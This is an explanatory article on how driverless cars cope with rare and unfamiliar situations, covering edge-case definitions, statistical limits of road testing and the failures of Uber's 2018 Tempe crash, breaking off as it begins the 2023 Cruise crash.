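# Rare and unfamiliar situations in driverless cars: what the deployment record shows about generalisation

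## What is a driverless car, and what counts as unfamiliar to it?

A driverless car does all the driving itself on public roads, with no human driver in the vehicle. Most driverless cars in service are robotaxis, which passengers hail through a phone app. The leading American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. By August 2026 Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

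The software in these cars learned much of its driving from recorded examples, so its record bears on whether machine-learning systems can generalise, which means performing well in situations that their training data did not contain. Generalisation is harder than narrow competence, which means performing very well at one task under conditions like those in training. Handling a million ordinary intersections does not show whether a car can handle one with a fire engine parked across it.

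### Who is responsible for the driving

Engineers and regulators classify automated cars from Level 0 to Level 5, using a scale from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ mainly in who is responsible for the driving. According to *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a Level 2 system steers and controls the speed while the driver stays fully responsible and keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area, and nobody on board needs to be able to drive. A Level 5 system would work without limits on place or conditions. Level 4 is the highest level in use, according to *Rise of the machines*, a study by Teoh, Kidd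 and Riexinger (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is driver assistance that Tesla is trying to develop into full autonomy, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that route a "false summit" because human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over the novel situations that engineers need to find. Waymo is Tesla's rival and the remark is partly advertising, but a mile with a supervisor at the wheel is still weaker evidence of how a car copes alone than a mile without one.

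Humans still have a role at Level 4. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of state rules from April 2026, lists the parts of the driving task as steering, speed control, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination. The rules distinguish a remote assistant, who sends the car information or revised goals, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes. Waymo uses remote assistance, but its cars still count as Level 4 because the software does the driving throughout.

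### One intersection, step by step

Waymo (2020) used an example to explain what its maps are for. A Waymo car is heading for an intersection while another car approaches a stop sign on the cross street.

Long before the trip, staff drive sensor-equipped vehicles down each street of a new area, and the company turns the recordings into a three-dimensional map with lane lines, crosswalks, traffic signals, stop signs and speed limits. On the road, software locates the car by matching live sensor readings against this map, since satellite positioning is unreliable in tunnels and between tall buildings. The map also shows that the other driver has a stop sign, which the sensors could miss.

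Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses and times their return, which gives the shape and position of an approaching car. Radar measures the car's distance and speed, and keeps working in rain and fog. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, such as those on traffic lights and signs. Waymo fits 29 cameras to its Jaguar I-PACE.

The next step is detection. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a neural network combines the sensor readings over time into a set of objects with their attributes. The network also passes on "embeddings", strings of numbers that can hold detail beyond the listed objects and attributes. The software then predicts several paths that each object might take. For example, a car approaching a stop sign will most likely stop, but if it is going too fast to stop, it will more likely drive straight through the intersection.

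The planner has to allow for it. It generates a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and in this case the trajectory should slow the car before the two paths cross. A separate validation layer checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. In the last step, control, the car turns the trajectory into steering and braking. By then new readings have arrived and the cycle starts again.

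Waymo also runs a slower vision-language model alongside, trained on images and text together, for scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. The company acknowledges that such models are too slow, and too weak at judging space, to control a car by themselves. Some developers instead merge all the stages into an end-to-end model, a single learned network that maps sensor data to a driving path. Waymo keeps explicit representations of objects and lanes between the stages so that its validation layer can check them.

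By 2021, every major part of the software, from perception to planning, relied on machine learning (Waymo, 2021). The judgement that the other driver will not stop therefore rests largely on patterns in past examples, and much less on rules written by engineers. This works well in ordinary traffic, but an error on something unfamiliar passes from one stage to the next. Hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops in the Fashion District of Los Angeles, and Waymo's mapping teams flagged them early as objects that a car could mistake for pedestrians about to cross. A detector that made this mistake would report a crowd of people to the next stage, and the planner, though working correctly, would wait for them.

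### What the designers allow and what the data contain

A driverless car has two different boundaries, one of which its makers set deliberately. This is the operational design domain, the set of conditions (area, road types, speeds, weather, time of day) in which they intend the system to drive. Through 2024, Waymo's domain excluded freeways, according to Teoh and colleagues, and in the San Francisco Bay Area it covered roughly only the city. When a car leaves its domain, or a fault keeps it from driving reliably, it falls back to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.

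The other boundary comes from the training data, so nobody draws it. The training distribution is the range of situations in the data a system learned from, and how often each one occurs there. An input unlike those data is out-of-distribution. A burning truck on a dry city street at noon can be well inside the operational design domain but far outside the training distribution. Permits and service maps don't show which situations are out-of-distribution.

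Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* pictures the training data as clusters of points, with dry roads in one cluster and wet roads in another. A damp road after rain falls between the two, and the system might treat it arbitrarily as either. A frozen or flooded road lies so far from both that the data give the system no basis for a response. Koopman calls any object, event or combination an edge case if it is under-represented in the training data or missing from it. The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

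Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give the idea a mathematical form, using the near-synonym "corner case". Write D for the training data, x for a new sensor reading such as a camera image, and y for its correct label. The reading is a corner case if and only if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0,

which means that the pair has almost no probability under the distribution of the training data. There are two ways of getting there. In a "semantic" corner case something in the scene is new and its label is missing from the data, so P_D(y) ≈ 0; an unfamiliar animal on an otherwise normal street would qualify. In a "covariate" corner case the labels are familiar, P_D(y) > 0, but the image as a whole is not, P_D(x) ≈ 0. A system trained only in clear weather meets one in its first fog.

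Because no camera image ever repeats exactly, applying the formula requires a measure of closeness to determine what counts as nearly zero. In one version, Schmidt and colleagues estimate it from the distance between a new image and its nearest neighbours in a network's internal representation, so the result depends on which images that network has learned to treat as similar. Their definition also considers only one image at a time, so it leaves out danger that shows only over a sequence, or that a driver has to infer, such as a child who might run out from between parked cars.

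### Four grades of unfamiliarity

The mildest grade of unfamiliarity is a new instance of a known kind, such as the car on the cross street. The software has never encountered that particular car at that speed on that corner, but it has encountered thousands like it. Training is meant to cover this sort of novelty and usually does. The software can still fail when the instance has a feature that the training data lacked. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

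A situation can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar things in a new way. Researchers call the ability to handle such combinations compositional generalisation. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives a toy example in which a model that has learned from yellow apples and green bananas should recognise a green apple. Koopman's driving example uses a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set contains. If the sign is on a fixed pole and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The essential difference is whether the pole is planted in the ground. A high-visibility vest or traffic cones would also be clues, though the cones may be round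 the corner. A car that confuses the two cases either drives into a work zone against instructions or waits at a fixed sign for a pedestrian to turn it.

Ordinary streets are full of such combinations. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), a classification of corner cases, includes people pictured on a billboard, and Waymo's engineers have had to deal with stop signs reflected in shop windows, which lidar helps to identify as reflections. There are far too many combinations to collect them all, since a thousand familiar elements form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Most of those need no special response, but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

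Shifted conditions, such as another city, a different type of road, snow or night, change the whole scene at once. The scene may contain the same kinds of objects, but they look different. Sometimes the objects look the same but the right response changes, which the covariate definition does not capture. For example, San Francisco has "Safety Zones" where buses and streetcars pick up passengers, and drivers may not pass a stopped bus there at more than 10 mph unless signs indicate otherwise. A system trained in Phoenix could identify every object in that scene correctly and still break the law. Waymo addressed this by adding the zones to its map.

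The last grade is a new kind of event, one with nothing closely similar in the driving data. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, with enough room for the car to pass, but the danger of fire is a reason to turn round. On July 4, 2026, in San Francisco, a man ran in front of a stopped Waymo, put a firework on the street and lit it. The car, with two passengers inside, drove forward over the firework as it exploded.

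These grades run roughly from near the training data to far from it, but the farther ones are not harder in every respect. A single incident can belong to more than one grade. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks corner cases by how difficult they are to detect, and it rates a change of place or weather as easier to detect than a familiar object in an odd setting. This ranking makes sense because fog alters the entire image, whereas a hand-held stop sign is unusual only in its setting.

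### Rare in the data, ordinary on the street

On the data-based definitions, whether a situation is an edge case depends on how common it is in a system's training data, not on how often it happens in the world, although people tend to take the term to mean a freak event. Schmidt and colleagues note that one earlier classification listed the traffic jam as an anomaly, while the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Koopman mentions high-visibility vests, which are common in cities but missing from the data if the recording vehicles avoided construction zones. Conversely, a one-in-a-million event stops being an edge case for a system if engineers stage or simulate it until it is common in the training data.

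Matthew Raifman, who heads work on driverless cars and transport policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times in August 2026 that crowds of tens of thousands at a marathon or a festival are normal for a weekend in a big city. He was speaking after Waymo cars had blocked streets around San Francisco's July 4 fireworks, and he said some of these situations are "edge cases for autonomous vehicles, but not necessarily edge cases for transportation". Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, had written in July that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme edge cases either. Morrison meant how common these scenes are in the world, while Koopman is talking about the data, so they can both be right about the same emergency scene. Calling a situation an edge case does not excuse a company for failing to foresee it.

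Koopman also makes the stronger claim that any mistake by the car, apart from equipment faults, shows by definition that it has met an edge case. That definition makes the claim impossible to disprove, and saying that a car failed because the situation was unfamiliar then explains nothing. A network can also make mistakes in situations that its data covered well. The test that Schmidt and colleagues propose avoids this circularity because it is based on the data rather than the outcome. But outsiders can seldom apply it, because companies keep most of their training data private. When a driverless car fails in public, outsiders usually infer from the failure itself, and from how odd the scene looks to people, that the scene was unfamiliar to the car.

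### From research vans to 40 million miles a year

Self-steering cars existed before companies sold rides in them. Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues at the Bundeswehr University in Munich built a robotic van in the early 1980s, according to Vice, and by 1989 researchers at Carnegie Mellon had a neural network called ALVINN that could follow a road. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project began in 1984 and produced 11 generations of vehicles. One of them, a minivan, steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles between Pittsburgh and San Diego in July 1995, according to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2015). Two researchers on board controlled the throttle and brake, so the trip would rank as Level 1 on today's scale.

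The US military's research agency, DARPA, then staged races. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for crossing a desert route, but none of the 15 finalists completed it, and the best got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five teams finished a 132-mile desert course, with Stanford's the fastest. The 2007 Urban Challenge added traffic, merging, parking and intersections, and DARPA counted six finishers, led by Carnegie Mellon's car Boss. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Google started its self-driving project in 2009. The project later became Waymo.

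Driverless operation on any scale took another decade. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that Waymo's cars drove 65,000 miles in Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel between the start of 2019 and September 2020, compared with about six million automated miles with a trained operator in the seat. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

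Several rivals dropped out. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit at the end of 2020. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in October 2022. Apple gave up its car project in February 2024. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

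Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. No national rule requires it, and other operators release little or nothing, so Waymo's is the only series of any length. Teoh and colleagues reproduce it by city and year:

| Driverless miles (millions) | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Austin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.074 | – | – | – | 0.074 |
| 2021 | 0.328 | – | – | – | 0.328 |
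| 2022 | 0.454 | 0.070 | – | – | 0.524 |
| 2023 | 6.52 | 2.46 | 0.14 | – | 9.12 |
| 2024 | 20.9 | 13.5 | 5.03 | 0.555 | 40.0 |

Four-fifths of the 50 million miles in the table were driven in 2024, and less than two percent before 2023. From 2021 to 2024, human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, or more than 4,000 miles for each mile Waymo drove. Waymo (2026) reports a total of over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, so more than 80 percent of the company's driverless driving happened after 2024.

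## Why do rare events matter so much, and can road miles find them all?

Most of those 50 million miles were uneventful, as most driving is. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, according to *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). At that rate, human drivers would average about half a death over the same distance. Koopman compares the risk of dying in one mile of driving to the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot with three tickets. Even a record of a million miles would probably contain no fatal crash.

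Developers drive test miles to find the situations their car gets wrong, and to show that it is safe enough. They also train the software on recordings of those miles. The rarity of some situations makes all three tasks harder, but for different reasons.

### Two worlds with the same danger

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, presented at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that meets one unsafe "surprise" per million miles, and asked where its makers would be after a billion miles of testing. His rule is to test for three to ten times the intended distance between critical mishaps, so a target of no more than one per 100 million miles calls for up to a billion miles of testing. A billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

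Whether road miles can find every kind of surprise depends on how many kinds there are. If there are 100 kinds and the car meets each one once every 100 million miles, it meets one surprise per million miles. If there are 100,000 kinds and the car meets each one once every 100 billion miles, the total rate is the same, so a passenger would be equally safe in either case.

In both worlds a billion test miles produce about 1,000 surprises. In the 100-kind world these are the same 100 kinds, about ten times each. If the meetings are random, the chance of missing any given kind is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers almost certainly end up with the full list. In the 100,000-kind world each kind has only a 1 percent chance of turning up. The 1,000 surprises belong to about 995 different kinds, and when the engineers have fixed every one of them, 99 percent of the danger is still there:

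1,000,000 miles ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.01 million miles per surprise.

| After a billion test miles | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Different kinds found | 100 | about 995 |
| Danger left after fixing them | almost none | 99 percent |
| Miles per surprise afterwards | more than 20 billion | 1.01 million |

Halving the danger takes about 69 million miles in the 100-kind world and 69 billion in the other. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that finding enough of the unknown hazards might be economically infeasible, even for a company that has dealt with all the known ones.

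Real traffic may well contain a mixture of common and very rare surprises. If each kind accounted for half the danger, a billion miles of testing and fixing would roughly double the distance between surprises, to about two million miles. Nearly all of that gain would come in the first 300 million miles, and then progress would almost stop. Koopman calls this the heavy-tail testing ceiling. A company's early rate of improvement is therefore a poor guide to how far it can get by the same method.

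### What the calculation assumes

The model is very simple. Within each world, all kinds of surprise are equally frequent and equally dangerous. They turn up independently and at constant rates, and the streets do not change. The engineers notice every surprise and fix it perfectly the first time, without breaking anything else, but fixing one kind does not help with any other.

It is optimistic to assume that every fix works perfectly. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox" of software testing, in which debugging a program until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs that those tests can find. Bugs that involve slightly different conditions remain. If fixes often fail in this way, even the 100-kind world stays dangerous.

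If meeting one kind of rare event makes meeting another more or less likely, the average number of kinds found doesn't change, because it depends only on each kind's own chance of turning up. But meetings with the same kind may come in bursts, for example during a storm or a festival, and this makes a kind easier to miss. If meetings came ten at a time in the 100-kind world, a car fleet would still meet each kind ten times on average in a billion miles, but its chance of missing a given kind altogether would rise from 1 in 22,000 to 37 percent.

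The assumption that a fix for one kind of surprise never helps with another is pessimistic about the car, because it means the car does not generalise between kinds at all.

### Has anyone measured the real distribution?

There appears to be no published measurement of how heavy the tail is. Koopman's slide has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". A summary from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, warned only that a heavy tail "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing, and in 2026 Koopman still wrote that the distribution "might be" too heavy-tailed. The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than broken parts. According to a literature review, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard does not give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests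 16 methods for judging the remaining risk.

In Waymo's *WOD-E2E* study, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for challenging scenes, using hand-written rules and a vision-language model. Only 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent, met the criteria. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, which left 0.03 percent of the total. The researchers sorted the scenes into 11 broad groups, such as construction zones, cyclists and debris.

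These figures measure how rare challenging driving is, by criteria that Waymo chose in advance. They do not measure how often the car fails or how many kinds of failure there are, and the sample is too short for that. At one surprise per million miles, it would contain about six surprises in either of Koopman's worlds, and in each world all six would most likely differ from one another. Researchers also cannot safely extrapolate from ordinary driving. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that models of driver behaviour fitted to everyday data drastically underestimate the probability of rare dangerous scenarios.

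Counting how often each kind of rare event recurs would help estimate how many kinds have not yet been seen. Biologists estimate the number of uncaught species in a similar way, and *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) retells a famous case. A naturalist named Corbet had trapped butterflies in Malaya and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. One simple estimate takes the number of species caught once, subtracts the number caught twice, adds the number caught three times, and so on, which gives 75.

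A related method, Good–Turing estimation, puts the probability that the next catch will be a new species at roughly the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of catches. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine learning and notes that researchers have seldom connected it to the risks of deployment. In Koopman's 100,000-kind world, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be one-offs, so the estimate would correctly put 99 percent of the danger in kinds not yet seen. In the 100-kind world, there would be almost no one-offs.

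A company could tell these two worlds apart after 50 million miles, well short of a billion. By then it would have met about 50 surprises. In the 100-kind world, about nine kinds would already have turned up more than once, while in the other world almost certainly none would have. Deciding what counts as the same kind is harder. If engineers count all encounters with school buses as one kind, the tail of rare events looks short, but if they separate the encounters by street, weather and time of day, every encounter is unique.

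### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Counting deaths is enough to prove that a car is safe, even without a list of the ways it can fail. Kalra and Paddock first asked how far a car would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, here 1.09 in 100 million. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is R^n. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers could have a long run without a death by luck, but the longer the run, the less likely that is. For 95 percent confidence the run has to be so long that such a car would manage it only 5 percent of the time:

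R^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Since 2.996 is almost 3, the required distance is about three times the average distance between deaths, which is the lower end of Koopman's rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The requirement is much lower for more common outcomes, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Waymo's driverless total was close to 275 million miles by the end of June 2026, but Waymo's published safety comparison does not separate deaths from serious injuries.

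The 95 percent means that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that a car which passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe enough. That probability also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the car was safe enough.

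Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20 percent lower. Over 275 million miles human drivers would have three deaths on average and the car 2.4, a difference that would disappear in the ordinary play of chance. With more miles the expected gap grows in proportion to the distance, while the random variation grows only with its square root, so the gap eventually stands out. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

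n = λ × (z ÷ (H − λ))²,

where H is the human death rate, λ is the car's, and z is how many standard deviations the gap has to span. With z = 1.645, the usual value for 95 percent confidence, the result is 5 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 54 deaths over that distance and the car about 43. Even then the better car would pass only half the time, because its count would be above its own average about as often as below. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing, z has to rise to 2.487, and the distance becomes 11 billion miles.

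The gap between the car's death rate and the human one is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the miles needed. Showing that a car is only somewhat better than people therefore takes billions of miles, and an improvement of 5 percent would take 215 billion. By an exact count, a car with a death rate 80 percent below the human one would need about 580 million miles for the same confidence and the same chance of passing.

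Kalra and Paddock call even these results optimistic, because the calculation treats the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The calculation also assumes that every mile has the same, independent chance of a death, which is doubtful when the software or the roads change during the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a claim only about the version of the software that drove them, so the count returns to zero with every update. Zhao and colleagues are less strict and accept a constant rate as a first approximation if, for example, a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop prevents most of the failures that the changing software would cause.

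They also show how other evidence can shorten the test. Before any road testing, an assessor uses that evidence to state how confident they are that the car meets an ambitious safety goal. Many sets of prior beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. For example, the goal might be a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers, and the test might require a 95 percent probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The car would then need to drive 69 million miles without a death if the assessor started out 90 percent confident that it met the goal, 273 million at 50 percent and 477 million at 10 percent.

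An undecided assessor therefore needs almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. Only evidence gathered off the road, such as formal checks of the backup system or trustworthy simulation, can reduce that distance. Zhao and colleagues show how to use such evidence, but they do not refute Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about road miles alone.

### Why rare examples teach so little

A network may learn little from rare events even when the data contain them. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a comment in Nature Communications, Liu and Feng (2024) attribute this to how networks learn. Their 2022 preprint presents the argument at greater length.

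Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps. At each step the computer takes n examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the direction of change that would most improve the network's score on that example. Write Y_i for the gradient from example i. The network then moves in the average direction:

g_all = (1/n) × (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_n).

This average estimates the true gradient over all driving, with some random error from sampling. Liu and Feng divide all events into normal ones, A, and rare, critical ones, B. They define a second estimate, g_crit, which sets the gradient of every normal example to zero but still divides by n.

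They assume that the gradients of normal events cancel out on average, so that everything worth learning comes from the critical events. Both estimates are then correct on average, but g_all also contains the random variation of all the normal examples. Let ρ be the share of events that are critical. If the squared size of a gradient is independent of whether the event is critical, then for each parameter

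variance of g_all ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of g_crit.

To prove this, let μ be the true average gradient for one parameter. A single term of g_crit has variance E[Y² in B] − μ², where E[Y² in B] is the average of Y² with normal events counted as zero. By independence, E[Y² in B] equals ρ × E[Y²], so the variance is ρ × E[Y²] − μ². This is at most ρ × (E[Y²] − μ²), which is ρ times the variance of a single term of g_all.

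Liu and Feng use a share of one critical event in a million as an example. Suppose that every critical example has a gradient of +1, and that normal examples have +1 or −1 equally often. The true average is then one millionth. To estimate it with a typical error of 10 percent, g_crit needs 100 million examples, of which about 100 are critical, while g_all needs 100 trillion, a million times as many, as the theorem predicts. But g_crit still needs 100 million examples because ignoring the normal ones does not produce more critical ones.

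In Liu and Feng's analysis, an event ten times rarer makes the variance bound ten times larger. They describe the variance as growing "exponentially" with rarity only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, on which one in a million counts as 6.

The curse depends mostly on the independence assumption. Suppose the network already drives well in normal traffic, so normal examples have gradients of only +s or −s, with s much smaller than 1. In this example the ratio of the variances becomes 1 + s²/ρ. If s is 1, the ratio is about a million. If s is a tenth, it falls to about 10,000. If s is a thousandth, it is only 2, so the curse has almost gone even though the critical events are as rare as before.

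Liu and Feng acknowledge that the assumption holds mainly at the beginning of training, when the parameters are still random, and say it is not strictly necessary in practice. But at the beginning a driving network still has nearly everything to learn from ordinary traffic, so the gradients of normal events do not cancel out. Later in training they come closer to cancelling, but by then they have probably also shrunk. The two assumptions are therefore unlikely to hold at the same time for a network learning to drive. Both fit better in the task Liu and Feng use as their illustration, training simulated traffic to provoke crashes with a car under test, because there is nothing to learn from ordinary moments at any stage of that task.

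The problem remains in driving because people behave differently in the same scene, so a network that imitates them will always make some error on ordinary examples. The theorem does not give the size of s in a real driving network, which has to be measured. Liu and Feng also report that the usual methods for rebalancing data can handle imbalances of up to about a thousand to one, while imbalances in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one.

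To train only on critical events, developers must first identify them. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs examples of near misses that the car handled correctly. Developers can select or stage more examples of the dangers they know about, an idea that accelerated testing builds on, but no filter can find a kind of event that is missing from the recordings.

### What changes if lessons carry over

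Liu and Feng argue that rarity is the real problem and that whether the distribution is long-tailed is inessential. In Koopman's calculation, critical events are equally rare overall in both worlds and only the shape of the distribution differs, yet testing nearly eliminates the danger in one world and barely reduces it in the other. The results differ because Liu and Feng's theorem groups all critical events together, so only their total share matters, while Koopman counts each kind separately. Grouping them is reasonable if what the network learns from one critical event helps with the others. If the network must learn each kind separately, 100 critical examples can cover at most 100 kinds, leaving at least 99,900 of the 100,000 kinds in the larger world unlearned.

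Suppose that Koopman's 100,000 kinds of event fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that fixing one member of a family fixes them all. The car meets each family about once per billion miles, so a billion test miles find 63 percent of the families, and the distance between surprises rises to 2.7 million miles, compared with 1.01 million if each kind needs its own fix. With 100 families of 1,000 kinds each, the car meets every family about ten times, and the result is the same as if there were only 100 kinds. The limit on testing then depends on how many separate problems the events pose for the car, however many kinds of event there are.

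The three calculations don't show how large those families are for a real car. In a 2018 summary, Koopman expected that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation would help, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case is not always difficult, even if it never came up during development. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in less than 100 hours, and hope that models with broader knowledge could likewise manage without examples of every danger. But people start those hours with many years of experience of the world, so their example is a better argument for broad prior knowledge than for learning from little data.

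Generalisation would not shorten Kalra and Paddock's test in the same way. Even a car that handled every new situation correctly would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before the miles alone could show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers.

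## How did driverless cars fail in unfamiliar situations up to 2024?

How far the lesson from one rare event applies to others depends on why the car failed. For five failures up to 2024, investigation reports and recall filings give enough detail to trace, at least roughly, how the software got from what it sensed to what it did. One of these, Uber's fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, was not strictly driverless because an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but the software was driving. In a separate group of incidents, cars obstructed fire and police crews. These incidents don't always involve a crash, and much less information about them is public.

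### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road in Tempe, at a point with no crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

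According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either, although the software could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the software predicted its path without using the positions recorded before the change.

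The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the left lane |
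| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

Almost every time the software gave the woman a new label, it treated her as stationary, because it had only one position to work from and could not tell where she was going. When a label lasted long enough for the software to register movement, it assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before the impact. The software then planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

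The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real or to let the human driver act. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

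The delay may have removed the last chance to stop. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. The recorded speeds imply that it had about 73 feet left 1.2 seconds before impact, so full braking at that point might just have been enough, but a lag of a tenth of a second would have used up the margin. The software could not have braked that hard anyway, because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, and it needed 1.4 seconds to reach even 7 m/s².

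The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. The agency also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. These findings explain why nobody caught the software's mistake, but the mistake was no less serious, since the car would also have hit the woman if it had had no driver.

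People, bicycles and dark streets are all common, but the combination of a person pushing a bicycle in the middle of a block was unfamiliar. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* traces the failure to a design that did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, so the gap was at least partly in rules that engineers had written. The labels may also have kept changing because the training data had too few similar examples, but that is a guess.

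Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe, raised the limit on how quickly braking could change to 20 m/s³, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. The company reported that the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. This was Uber's own test, and it used the crash that had prompted the changes, so it is good evidence that the company fixed that failure but very little evidence that the software would handle a different unusual combination of circumstances.

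### A misread impact

The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, is the best documented of the later cases, because Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car. Exponent's report has many passages blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines of the two reports and disputed some of their conclusions.

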